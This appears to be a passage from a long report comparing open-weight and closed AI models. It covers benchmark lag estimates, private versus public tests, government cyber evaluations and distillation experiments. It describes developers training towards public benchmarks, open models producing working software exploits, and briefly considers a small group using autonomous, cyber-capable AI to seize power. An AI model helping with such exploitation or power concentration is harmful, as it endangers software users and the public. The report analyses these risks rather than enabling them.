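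The measured gap also depends on the date of the snapshot. Mozilla concedes in a caption in its report that "the gap resets every release cycle". On 17 July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 57 to Claude Fable 5's 60 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. By 1 September, when Mozilla's data end, Kimi K3 was two points behind. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 that same day. Artificial Analysis then changed the tests in its index, and on the new version Fable 5.1 scored 53 and Kimi K3 scored 44. The two versions are not comparable, so nobody can tell how much of the wider gap comes from the new leader and how much from the new tests.

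### Leaps and catch-up

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) build this cycle into their measurement in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history, because each one reflects what was difficult when it was designed. In their account, a leading company makes a discovery, uses it to train a much better model and jumps ahead. Others then work out what it did, partly by distillation, and the gap closes until the next jump.

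The study divides the period it covers into three eras and chooses benchmarks typical of each, from school mathematics problems in the first to long software and web research tasks in the latest. Within each era, it scales the results on each benchmark so that the best is 100, then averages them with equal weight. The researchers ran most of the tests themselves, using the settings and software available when each open model came out. The lag is the time open models took to match the closed model that began the era.

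| Era | Closed model that opened it | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | almost 20 months, counted from November 2022 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated DeepSeek R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agents, with another starting model | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

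Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with every era. The lags have clearly become shorter, but the claim of halving rests on three data points, and the last depends on which model marks the start of the latest era. They chose Opus 4.5 because experts generally regard it as the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 did better on their own benchmarks. If the era starts with GPT-5.2, the lag falls from 8.5 months to 6 rather than halving.

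Matching the model that opened an era is also easier than matching the frontier, because the leaders keep releasing better models. Cloutier and colleagues report that the leading companies released a new model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. An 8.5-month lag was therefore about two releases in the reasoning era, while 4.8 months is almost three releases now. Followers aren't necessarily falling behind, since each release may be a smaller improvement than it used to be. But they have sped up much less relative to the leaders than the drop in months suggests.

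### The latest series and its disagreements with others

The most recent series dates from 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts from the day a closed model first reached a given score to the day the weights of an equally good open model became public. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. Several flagship open models were two to six months behind at release:

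- Llama 3.1 405B: 71 days
- DeepSeek R1: 130 days
- Kimi K3: 95 days
- Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 days
- Amazon Ergo: 175 days

These are in order of release and show no steady trend in either direction. They are selected releases, so they are more useful for checking the range than for estimating an average. On 3 December, Amazon Ergo was the best American open model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese one, was about three months ahead of it.

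Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows the difference between the lag at release and the lag today. When its weights came out on 4 November 2026, it matched Fable 5.1, a model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had beaten it, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Meanwhile, Claude Fable 5.2 had become the top closed model, with 368 points to Kimi's 337.

The studies disagree most visibly when they measure the same model. According to Raschka, DeepSeek R1 matched the frontier of 130 days earlier, while Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 fell 12.1 points short of o1 and that only the updated version caught up, after 8.5 months. GLM-5.2 is 3.4 months behind according to yaroslavvb and 6 months behind according to Cloutier and colleagues. Based on the scores in the table Epoch AI published in July 2026, it was 6.9 months behind at release, if ties don't count.

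DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, is an extreme case of disagreement between indexes. yaroslavvb gives it the shortest lag on record, 2.2 months, because it matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Intelligence Index. On the ECI it scored 149.7, just below GPT-5, which was 8.5 months older. Counting misses of less than a point as ties reduces the ECI lag to 5.2 months, still more than twice yaroslavvb's figure. The choice of benchmarks therefore matters at least as much as the choice of formula. A lag of four months on one index and seven months on another may describe the same model, so the difference is not evidence that the lag changed over time.

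The opposite problem to saturation is a benchmark that is too hard for older models. yaroslavvb applies one recent version of the Intelligence Index to every model since 2023, and the early models all score near the bottom, where their order is noisy. The index ranked Solar Mini, a small model from early 2024, above stronger open models of the time, and yaroslavvb removed it by hand. Only 23 of the 324 open models in the data broke the record for open models, so one misplaced model can distort several months of the series.

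### Training towards the tests

Cloutier and colleagues explain how a developer can target a public benchmark by building many practice environments that closely resemble its tasks and training the model on them. Their own experience suggests that this matters, since they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their composite. They prefer it partly because Anthropic's products around it are better and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide.

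Leaders can also train towards benchmarks, so doing this shortens the measured lag only if followers do it more. Epoch AI thinks followers plausibly do, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models with similar public scores. *How far behind are open models?* estimated that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Less popular tests support the same conclusion. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind on a benchmark of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. The top score on that benchmark had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. Epoch measured a similar lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Developers have little reason to train for furniture assembly, so the longer lag might be more accurate for abilities that nobody has targeted. Or open models might just be weaker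 at interpreting images.

### When the clock starts

Most studies measure the lag from the leader's release, and measuring from an earlier date can make it much longer. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so counting from the announcement would add almost four months to the lag of every follower measured against o3.

Cloutier and colleagues consider the objection that recent lags look short only because Anthropic and OpenAI now spend longer on safety testing before a release. They reply that such delays are not new. GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, and even if Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 only 114 days later. This answers the objection, but the delay can still be harmful because a company can use a model internally the whole time. China matched GPT-4 14 months after its release, or about 21 months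 after it finished training.

Followers also finish training before they publish, so the measured lag is accurate if both sides wait equally long. It is too short when the leader holds its model back longer than the follower does. Raschka warns that companies may have reached his scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI lists the same limitation for its own figures, since the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. The ECI cannot include a model without enough public results, so it understates the capability of a company with a strong unreleased model.

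### Turnover at the top

GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's July 2026 analysis. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model stayed at the top for about seven weeks.

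Seven weeks is how long a model holds the top score, but a company can hold it longer by releasing the next top model itself. By the scores in Epoch AI's July table, the top model changed six times between August 2025 and early July 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Only two of these changes moved the lead to a different company, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI on 18 November 2025 and when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 retook the lead on 11 December. OpenAI held the highest score on all but 23 of the 329 days.

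Some of the changes are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In the May edition of the index, Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks from 19 February 2026. By July, Epoch AI had revised its score from 156.6 to 155.1, which erased that lead because an OpenAI model released two weeks before Gemini 3.1 Pro now scored higher. Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in July, a gap of about a week of progress at the frontier's usual speed.

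The narrow margins are better evidence of rivalry than the number of times the lead has changed. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, followed by Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164. So even a company that holds the top score almost all the time has a rival a few weeks or months behind, and possibly ahead in some important skill. This is good evidence of elite diffusion among the leading American developers, though much of that diffusion reflects their own research rather than copying.

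The lead changed hands 17 times among a few American companies, but this isn't evidence that capability has spread any further, because it could have happened whether everyone else was four months or three years behind. No Chinese or open model was among the leaders in the July table. The best Chinese model, Qwen3.7-Max, had 153.2 points and the best open model, GLM-5.2, had 152.7, compared with 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Frequent changes in the lead make it harder for one company to exploit its position against the others, but they offer much less protection if the companies cooperate or the US government directs them.

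## Private tests and government evaluations

A developer can raise a model's score on a public benchmark, without making the model much more capable at anything else, by training it on similar tasks or by building several versions and releasing whichever scores best. The benchmark's problems and answers may also end up in the training data, so the model remembers answers instead of working them out. On a private benchmark, whose problems the testers never publish, the model should not have seen the answers and the developer cannot pick the best-scoring version. The developer can still train the model on the general type of task, because testers usually describe what a private benchmark covers.

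Private tests are a stronger check than public ones on the second premise, that copies are as good as they look. If an open model matches a closed one on public problems but falls well short of it on unseen ones, its public score partly reflects preparation for the public test.

### Private against public benchmarks

A 2026 analysis on the LessWrong forum estimated that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It combined 17 benchmarks, 8 private and 9 public. The best open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on the private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months on the public ones.

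The analysis set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. This gave about 110 data points. Many benchmarks had no results for some important models, so each point required a judgement about whether the first recorded crossing was plausibly the real one. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements. The people running the analysis overruled some of them, always to include a point that the model had rejected.

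This method tends to give longer lags than asking which closed model the newest open model matches, because one release can close several gaps at once and the oldest gap counts at its full length. Kimi K2.5, for example, was less than ten months behind the frontier but closed a gap of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The 8 to 10 months are therefore not directly comparable with yaroslavvb's 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. Comparing private with public benchmarks is fairer because the method is the same for both.

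Several things could still exaggerate the difference, including how the models are hosted. Testers who want to keep their problems secret often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. These companies sometimes set a model up slightly wrong, and a small loss of performance is hard to detect. Three of the private benchmarks, including METR's measurements of task length, use such hosts. Any loss would make open models look worse mainly on private tests.

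Leaked problems could also make the lag look too long. Testers can run an open model on their own machines, but to test a closed model they have to send the problems to its developer's servers. The ARC-AGI puzzles have been exposed in this way, and OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath. If this exposure raised the closed models' scores, they crossed thresholds too early. The private benchmarks also cover different subjects from the public ones. All three reasoning benchmarks in the sample are private, so if open models were weak at reasoning, it would look the same as a weakness on unseen problems.

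The factor of two is therefore probably an overestimate. However, the gap on real work might be even larger than on private tests, because closed developers have more business customers and more varied data, though this argument is labeled speculation in the analysis. In the analysis, the gap had also grown on both sets of benchmarks since January 2025, when DeepSeek R1 came out. The two sets have no benchmark in common, so their agreement is some evidence that the growth is real.

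### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, avoided the hosting problem by downloading GLM-5.2's weights and running the model on its own cloud servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reproduced two of the scores published by Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. CAISI tested the American models with the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off. Developers can do that but ordinary customers cannot, so this is the right comparison for judging what a leader could do with its own model.

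The scores below are percentages. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test. A model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and CAISI runs the result against hidden test cases.

| Benchmark | Problems | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
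| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | Public | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting software flaws) | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GPT-5.5 was less than 6 points ahead of GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, and 36 points ahead on PortBench, a private one. Scores near 100% leave little room for a gap, but comparing odds, which allows for this, gives a similar result. GPT-5.5's odds of passing a test case were about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified and 5 times on PortBench. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

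This supports the LessWrong result, and bad hosting cannot explain it. But the two software tests differ in size as well as secrecy, since rewriting a whole program is a larger job than fixing one fault. On ExploitBench, which is public, GLM-5.2 still scored only about half as much as the two American models. A public test can therefore reveal a large gap if it is difficult, and an easy test hides the gap even if nobody has trained for it.

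Small choices in how a test is set up can also change scores by more than the gap between models on easy tests. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics benchmarks, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. That drop is larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and either American model on OTIS AIME 2025.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as capable at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Like the ECI, CAISI's method combines all the benchmarks into one number for each model, so a large shortfall on one benchmark is averaged with near-ties on others. Of the nine benchmarks for which CAISI listed GLM-5.2's scores, only PortBench is private. The six-month estimate is independent, but it rests mostly on problems that developers could have seen.

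In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That is far closer to the ECI's strict figure of 8.5 months than to yaroslavvb's 2.2 months.

### Cyber capabilities

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has measured the cyber skills of frontier models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open models lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

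The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. Someone with a technical background and little security experience could do the easiest, while the hardest usually need an expert with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI found that the same models matched when it used its full set of 96 tasks and a limit on computation twenty times as high, so the results don't depend much on that limit.

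The upper end comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers and has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stalled, and got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

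The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier of cyber capability even then. DeepSeek V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks, although it was only five months behind on short tasks.

| Measurement of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag at release |
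|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, by AISI | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks, by CAISI | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall capability, by CAISI | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks, by AISI | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |

AISI's finding that the lag has shrunk since 2025 seems to conflict with the LessWrong analysis, in which the gap grew over the same period. Both could be right, since AISI tested cyber skills and the LessWrong analysis covers mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. The evidence for a shrinking lag is also fairly thin. AISI's newer range comes from two open models and overlaps with the older range, and the older tests were internal. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open models will soon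 match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (23 July 2026) found Kimi K3 stronger than GLM-5.2 but far weaker than the leading American models. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, where the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The best American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit on about 20 of the 41 problems, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. A few days earlier, Kimi K3 had been only three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index.

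The joint test was preliminary and did not estimate the lag in months. Its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability is based only on ExploitBench, so the uncertainty is wide. Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

Long tasks may magnify small differences in reliability. If, as a simplification, a model has the same chance of success at each of the 32 steps and stops at its first failure, it needs about a 98.7% chance per step to finish 65% of the time, and about 93.1% to finish 10% of the time. Under the same assumption, the models would reach about step 26 and step 12 on average, not too far from the 28.5 and 17 that the testers observed. Real steps differ in difficulty, and one success in ten attempts is a tiny sample. Still, the calculation shows how a follower can come close to the leader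 on short tasks and fail most of the time on long ones.

By October 2026 the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber version of the ECI was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI found level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI and CAISI had found a lag of only four months for GLM-5.2 on cyber skills, but the benchmarks differ, so the figures are not good evidence that the lag is growing. They are compatible with AISI's warning that the jumps of April 2026 might take longer to copy. On any of these measures, followers are far enough along to cause harm. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

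Developers can also choose to lengthen an open model's lag. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity material from the training of the Kimi K3.1 Pro version whose weights it planned to publish. On Moonshot AI's own test of recently discovered software flaws, that version solved 81.0% of the problems, compared with 90.5% for the original and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. If independent testers confirm the improvement over Kimi K3, the next measured cyber lag could be much shorter even with the material removed. A test of the published weights alone would then slightly understate what Moonshot AI can do.

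### Kimi K3.1 Pro on two versions of an index

On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) added private test sets to its Intelligence Index and gave them more weight "to prevent gaming". It also dropped GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy. On 27 October, it announced version 5, the first in which most of the index uses private data (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on the index just before the second change and scored 55, according to kv.by, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. On version 5 it scored 46, while Opus 5.5 again scored 58, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Artificial Analysis has announced the move to private data, and the scores come from the two press reports. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12 without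 any change in either model, so the increase must be due to the change in tests. Kimi K3's similar drop in September had coincided with the arrival of a new leader.

Followers training towards public tests may not account for the whole nine-point fall, because Version 5 changed the kind of work tested as well as the secrecy of the tests. It puts 60% of its weight on private problems or hidden answers, but it also gives much more weight to tasks in which a model works for a long time with tools. One of its coding tests, FrontierCode 2.0, measures whether the people who maintain a software project would accept the model's changes, whereas older tests only checked whether the code ran. The totals don't show how much of the fall came from each change.

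In version 5, Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and the individual results are more informative than the total. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. On FrontierCode 2.0 it scored 25.5%, almost the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, and Opus 5.5 scored higher than all three. The large gaps were in expert knowledge and science. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of very difficult questions, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench-Science it scored 34%, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

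Terminal-Bench 4.0 is also the test on which Kimi improved most suspiciously. Kimi K3 scored only 13% there, according to kv.by. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same architecture and number of parameters, and differs mainly in having had much more later-stage training. The score alone doesn't show whether the increase from 13% to about two thirds within a few months reflects a genuine gain in command-line work, heavy practice on that kind of task, or both.

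In Raschka's series on the Progress Index, the same model was only two to three months behind the frontier. That may be consistent with the 12-point gap on version 5, which could correspond to two months or to six, depending on how quickly closed models gained those 12 points. Finding out would require version 5 scores for a series of older closed models.

The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were not yet public when version 5 came out. The best open model that people could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below the 36 scored by Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. A developer's announcement can therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than the models outsiders can run at the time.

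Private tests do not always favour the leaders. AA-Briefcase is a private benchmark of office work, in which models go through thousands of files to produce spreadsheets and other documents. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came second on it, with an Elo rating of 1543 to Claude Fable 5's 1574. On the usual Elo scale, a 31-point lead means winning about 54% of pairwise comparisons. Kimi K3 averaged nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, so extra computation may have made up for some lack of ability. Still, this is strong evidence against the idea that followers' abilities disappear when the problems are new.

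### Which abilities spread fastest

Skills in competition mathematics, short science questions and self-contained programming tasks spread fastest. On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models in school mathematics, but the leaders were so close to the maximum score that the test could not have shown much of a gap. The results for command-line work and office documents are better evidence of fast copying, because the followers were still close on tests that could have shown a larger gap.

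Models that trail the frontier are further behind on long autonomous tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind on simulated networks and four months behind on short tasks. This is the clearest comparison because the same institute tested the same model in the same field. A commenter on the LessWrong analysis gives an older example from METR, which found in November 2025 that a Kimi K2 model could complete tasks of about an hour half the time, matching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model eight or nine months older. Mozilla's more recent estimate of a 4.4-month lag also used METR's data, so the ability to do long software tasks may now be spreading faster than it did. AISI's tests use too few networks to show whether the same is true of long attacks.

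Followers also lag in broad expert knowledge, judging by HLE-Diamond, though that result is a gap in points on one date and can't be read as a lag in months. In cyber skills, followers trail by about four months on short tasks and six or seven on harder or longer ones, and in July 2026 Kimi K3 still could not manage the most advanced exploits.

The abilities that rivals are slower to copy matter more to the danger posed by a dominant developer. A small group trying to take power would need AI that can work for days without much human help, and probably AI that can break into or defend computer systems. A rival whose model is almost as good only at tasks like spreadsheets would be a weak check on such a group. Rivals probably lag by six to eight months in the abilities that matter here, about twice the lag in the most favourable public measurements.

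## Controlled experiments on distillation

Tests of finished models can't show how much a follower gained from distilling its rivals' models, because outsiders rarely know how it trained its own. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the teacher and student models themselves, change one part of the training and measure the difference. This can show which abilities carry over, how much data that takes and how small a student can be and still learn them. But most published experiments use models well below the frontier.

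### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way for companies to make their own models cheaper to run. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained smaller networks to produce the same outputs as networks that were too expensive to offer to many users.

A program that classifies pictures gives a probability to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Shown a photograph of a BMW, it might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times higher than that of "carrot". The label "BMW" in an ordinary training set contains no such information about which things resemble each other. Unfortunately, these probabilities can be as small as one in a million, too small to influence the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore flattened them. The network computes a score z for each answer, and the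 probability of answer i is:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it moves the probabilities closer together. In this invented example, the picture shows a handwritten 2 and there are only three possible answers.

| Answer | Teacher's score | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 5 | Student's score | Student at T = 1 | Student at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
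| 2 | 10 | 99.7% | 68% | 6 | 93.6% | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25% | 21% | 2 | 1.7% | 22% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.01% | 11% | 3 | 4.7% | 27% |

The student already gives the right answer a probability of 94%, so the correct label has little left to teach it. But it rates a 7 as more likely than a 3, while the teacher does the opposite. At T = 5 this mistake is large enough to train on. Training reduces the following loss:

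loss = (1 − w) × T² × H(p, q) + w × H(y, r)

Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the high temperature, y is the correct label, and r is the student's probabilities at T = 1. H(a, b) = −Σ a_i ln b_i is the cross-entropy, which for a given a is smallest when b equals a. In the example, H(p, q) is 0.92 and would fall to 0.83 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The factor T² compensates for the high temperature, which weakens the training signal from the first term by a factor of about T². Hinton and colleagues got the best results with a small w, so the student learned mostly from the teacher rather than the labels.

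"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The large teacher network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when trained to match the teacher. Distillation therefore closed 91% of the gap in errors between the smaller network and the teacher.

They then removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test. It mainly erred by answering "3" too rarely. After the researchers corrected this with a single adjustment, tuned on the test images themselves, it recognised 98.6%. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had contained enough information for the student to learn what a 3 looks like. However, a student that saw only 7s and 8s got 47.3% of all digits wrong, or 13.2% after a similar adjustment. So a student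 can learn about one subject from a teacher's outputs on others, but much less well when the examples are narrow.

### Learning from text alone

A language model is also a classifier, since at each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. But companies that sell access to closed models usually provide only the text, not the full probabilities. A rival can therefore only collect answers and train its student to predict them token by token, with a loss of −ln q for each token, where q is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote.

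Averaged over many samples from the same starting point, this loss equals the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities at T = 1. In principle, then, a student can learn the same thing from enough text, but it needs far more data. If the teacher in the table output only its answers, it would answer "3" about once in 400 attempts and "7" about once in 8,000, so the student would need thousands of answers to learn what it could learn from one list of probabilities. Long texts also almost never repeat the same starting point.

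The word "distillation" now covers more than this. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, an essay from a newsletter on open models, applies it to using a stronger model to write example answers, judge which of two answers is better, or check the student's work. Infobae's *China usa modelos de IA de Estados Unidos para entrenar sistemas propios* (2026), a summary of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a case with two teachers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

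### The disappointing results of 2023

The best-known experiment on learning from text alone found that student models mostly copied the teacher model's style. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, were responding to claims that small open models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. They fine-tuned three existing models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens, mainly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

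About 70 paid raters compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal or better. But on standard tests of knowledge, factual questions and programming, the students scored no higher than before training, and sometimes lower. More data of the same kind did not help. In one example, the student explained a machine-learning method with a confident overview and a list, as ChatGPT did, but every point was wrong.

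Copying a narrow skill worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers modeled on a benchmark that tests factual knowledge of Wikipedia subjects. A student model trained on these improved greatly on the benchmark and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy there. A developer could raise its score on a public benchmark in the same way.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation would need an enormous amount of data or a much better starting model, and advised open developers to build better starting models. Their result is still a good reason to be cautious about human ratings, but it's weak evidence about distillation today because their student models were small, their largest dataset was tiny by current standards, and ChatGPT's answers at the time did not include long reasoning.

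### What reasoning traces add

The answer to a problem in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, is a whole number no greater than 999, so a student model that sees only the answers learns from at most three digits per problem. A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens and includes the choice of method, intermediate results, checks and abandoned attempts. The student model learns to predict each of these steps, some of which are useful for other problems.

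DeepSeek's R1 is the most useful teacher for studying distillation because anyone can read its reasoning traces. Epoch AI compiled the scores of four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on MATH, a set of competition math problems, after the models were trained on R1's outputs.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
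| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student comes close to its teacher, R1, on all three tests. The student's small size is less impressive than it looks, because it does almost as much calculation per token as R1, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. The table counts only that part, but R1 has many more parameters in which to store knowledge.

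How much ability the smaller students keep depends heavily on the test. Going from 14 to 7 billion parameters lowers the score by 1 point on MATH, 10 on GPQA and 14 on AIME. Even the smallest student looks like a fair copy of the teacher on MATH, but on GPQA, which has four options per question, it scores only 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing. It keeps about a fifth of the teacher's advantage over guessing, while the largest student keeps four fifths. Small students seem to keep familiar kinds of mathematics much better than science knowledge, which is consistent with followers doing poorly on private tests of expert knowledge.

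The models distilled from R1 are close to a best case for distillation from traces, since a rival of OpenAI or Anthropic would usually get only summaries of the traces. The table also doesn't show how much of each score came from R1, because the Qwen models could already solve some of the problems before distillation.

### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI estimated how much R1's students gained from their teacher by asking how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match their scores. Distillation cut the compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI found this discrepancy suspicious and concluded that a single benchmark is a poor guide. Its estimate of a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities relies on other evidence, mainly Olmo 3 and OpenAI's mini models.

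That evidence is also weak. The saving is in training tokens for Olmo 3 and in parameters for the mini models, and Epoch AI notes that neither translates exactly into compute. The case for the mini models also relies partly on human preferences, which Gudibande and colleagues showed can fail to reflect most of the gap in ability.

The amount of data needed is not a serious obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, roughly 27 times the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues used. It also estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 4 billion would cost $40,000 and 100 billion would cost $1 million. A large training run can cost tens of millions. The buyer also keeps the data. According to Infobae, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team can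 reuse the answer to an expensive query to an American model.

A teacher model's outputs are only useful to a developer that can train on them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI companies, says that a student model's ability depends partly on how many of those outputs its developer obtains and how much compute the developer has for training. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. Distillation therefore reduces the compute a follower needs, but it doesn't let a developer with almost no compute reach the frontier.

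### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Copying a teacher's solutions leaves a student model poorly prepared for its own mistakes. The solutions show how to continue from points the teacher reached. Once the student makes an error the teacher would not have made, it has few examples of how to recover, and such errors accumulate over a long task.

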